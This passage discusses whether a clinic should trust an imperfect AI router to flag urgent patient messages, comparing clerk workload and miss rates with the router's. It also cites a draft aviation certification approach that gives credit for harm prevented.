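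The clinic could avoid relying on the router for urgency by having a clerk read every message before it goes to renewals or appointments. Reading these 760 messages at 30 seconds each would take more than six hours a day. The router would then mainly sort the queue, and it would be much easier to approve for that use, but the clinic would lose most of the time it had hoped to save. The clerk would also miss some urgent messages.

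That last point is the best argument for accepting an imperfect router. If clerks working alone miss five urgent patients a month, a desk that uses the router and misses three is safer. Certifiers have traditionally assessed what happens when a system fails and given no credit for the harm it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer, though never for the most catastrophic failures. To make a similar argument, the clinic would have to test its clerks on the same urgent messages as its router.
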